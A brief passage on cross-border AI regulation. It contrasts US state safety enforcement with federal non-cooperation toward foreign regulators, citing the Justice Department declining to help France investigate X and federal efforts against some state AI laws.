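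The United States currently does all three. Some states enforce their own safety duties, American courts do not help foreign regulators collect fines, and the Justice Department has refused to help France investigate X. A European regulator that needs an American developer's cooperation may therefore get more help from California than from federal authorities, although the federal government is trying to have some state AI laws struck down.
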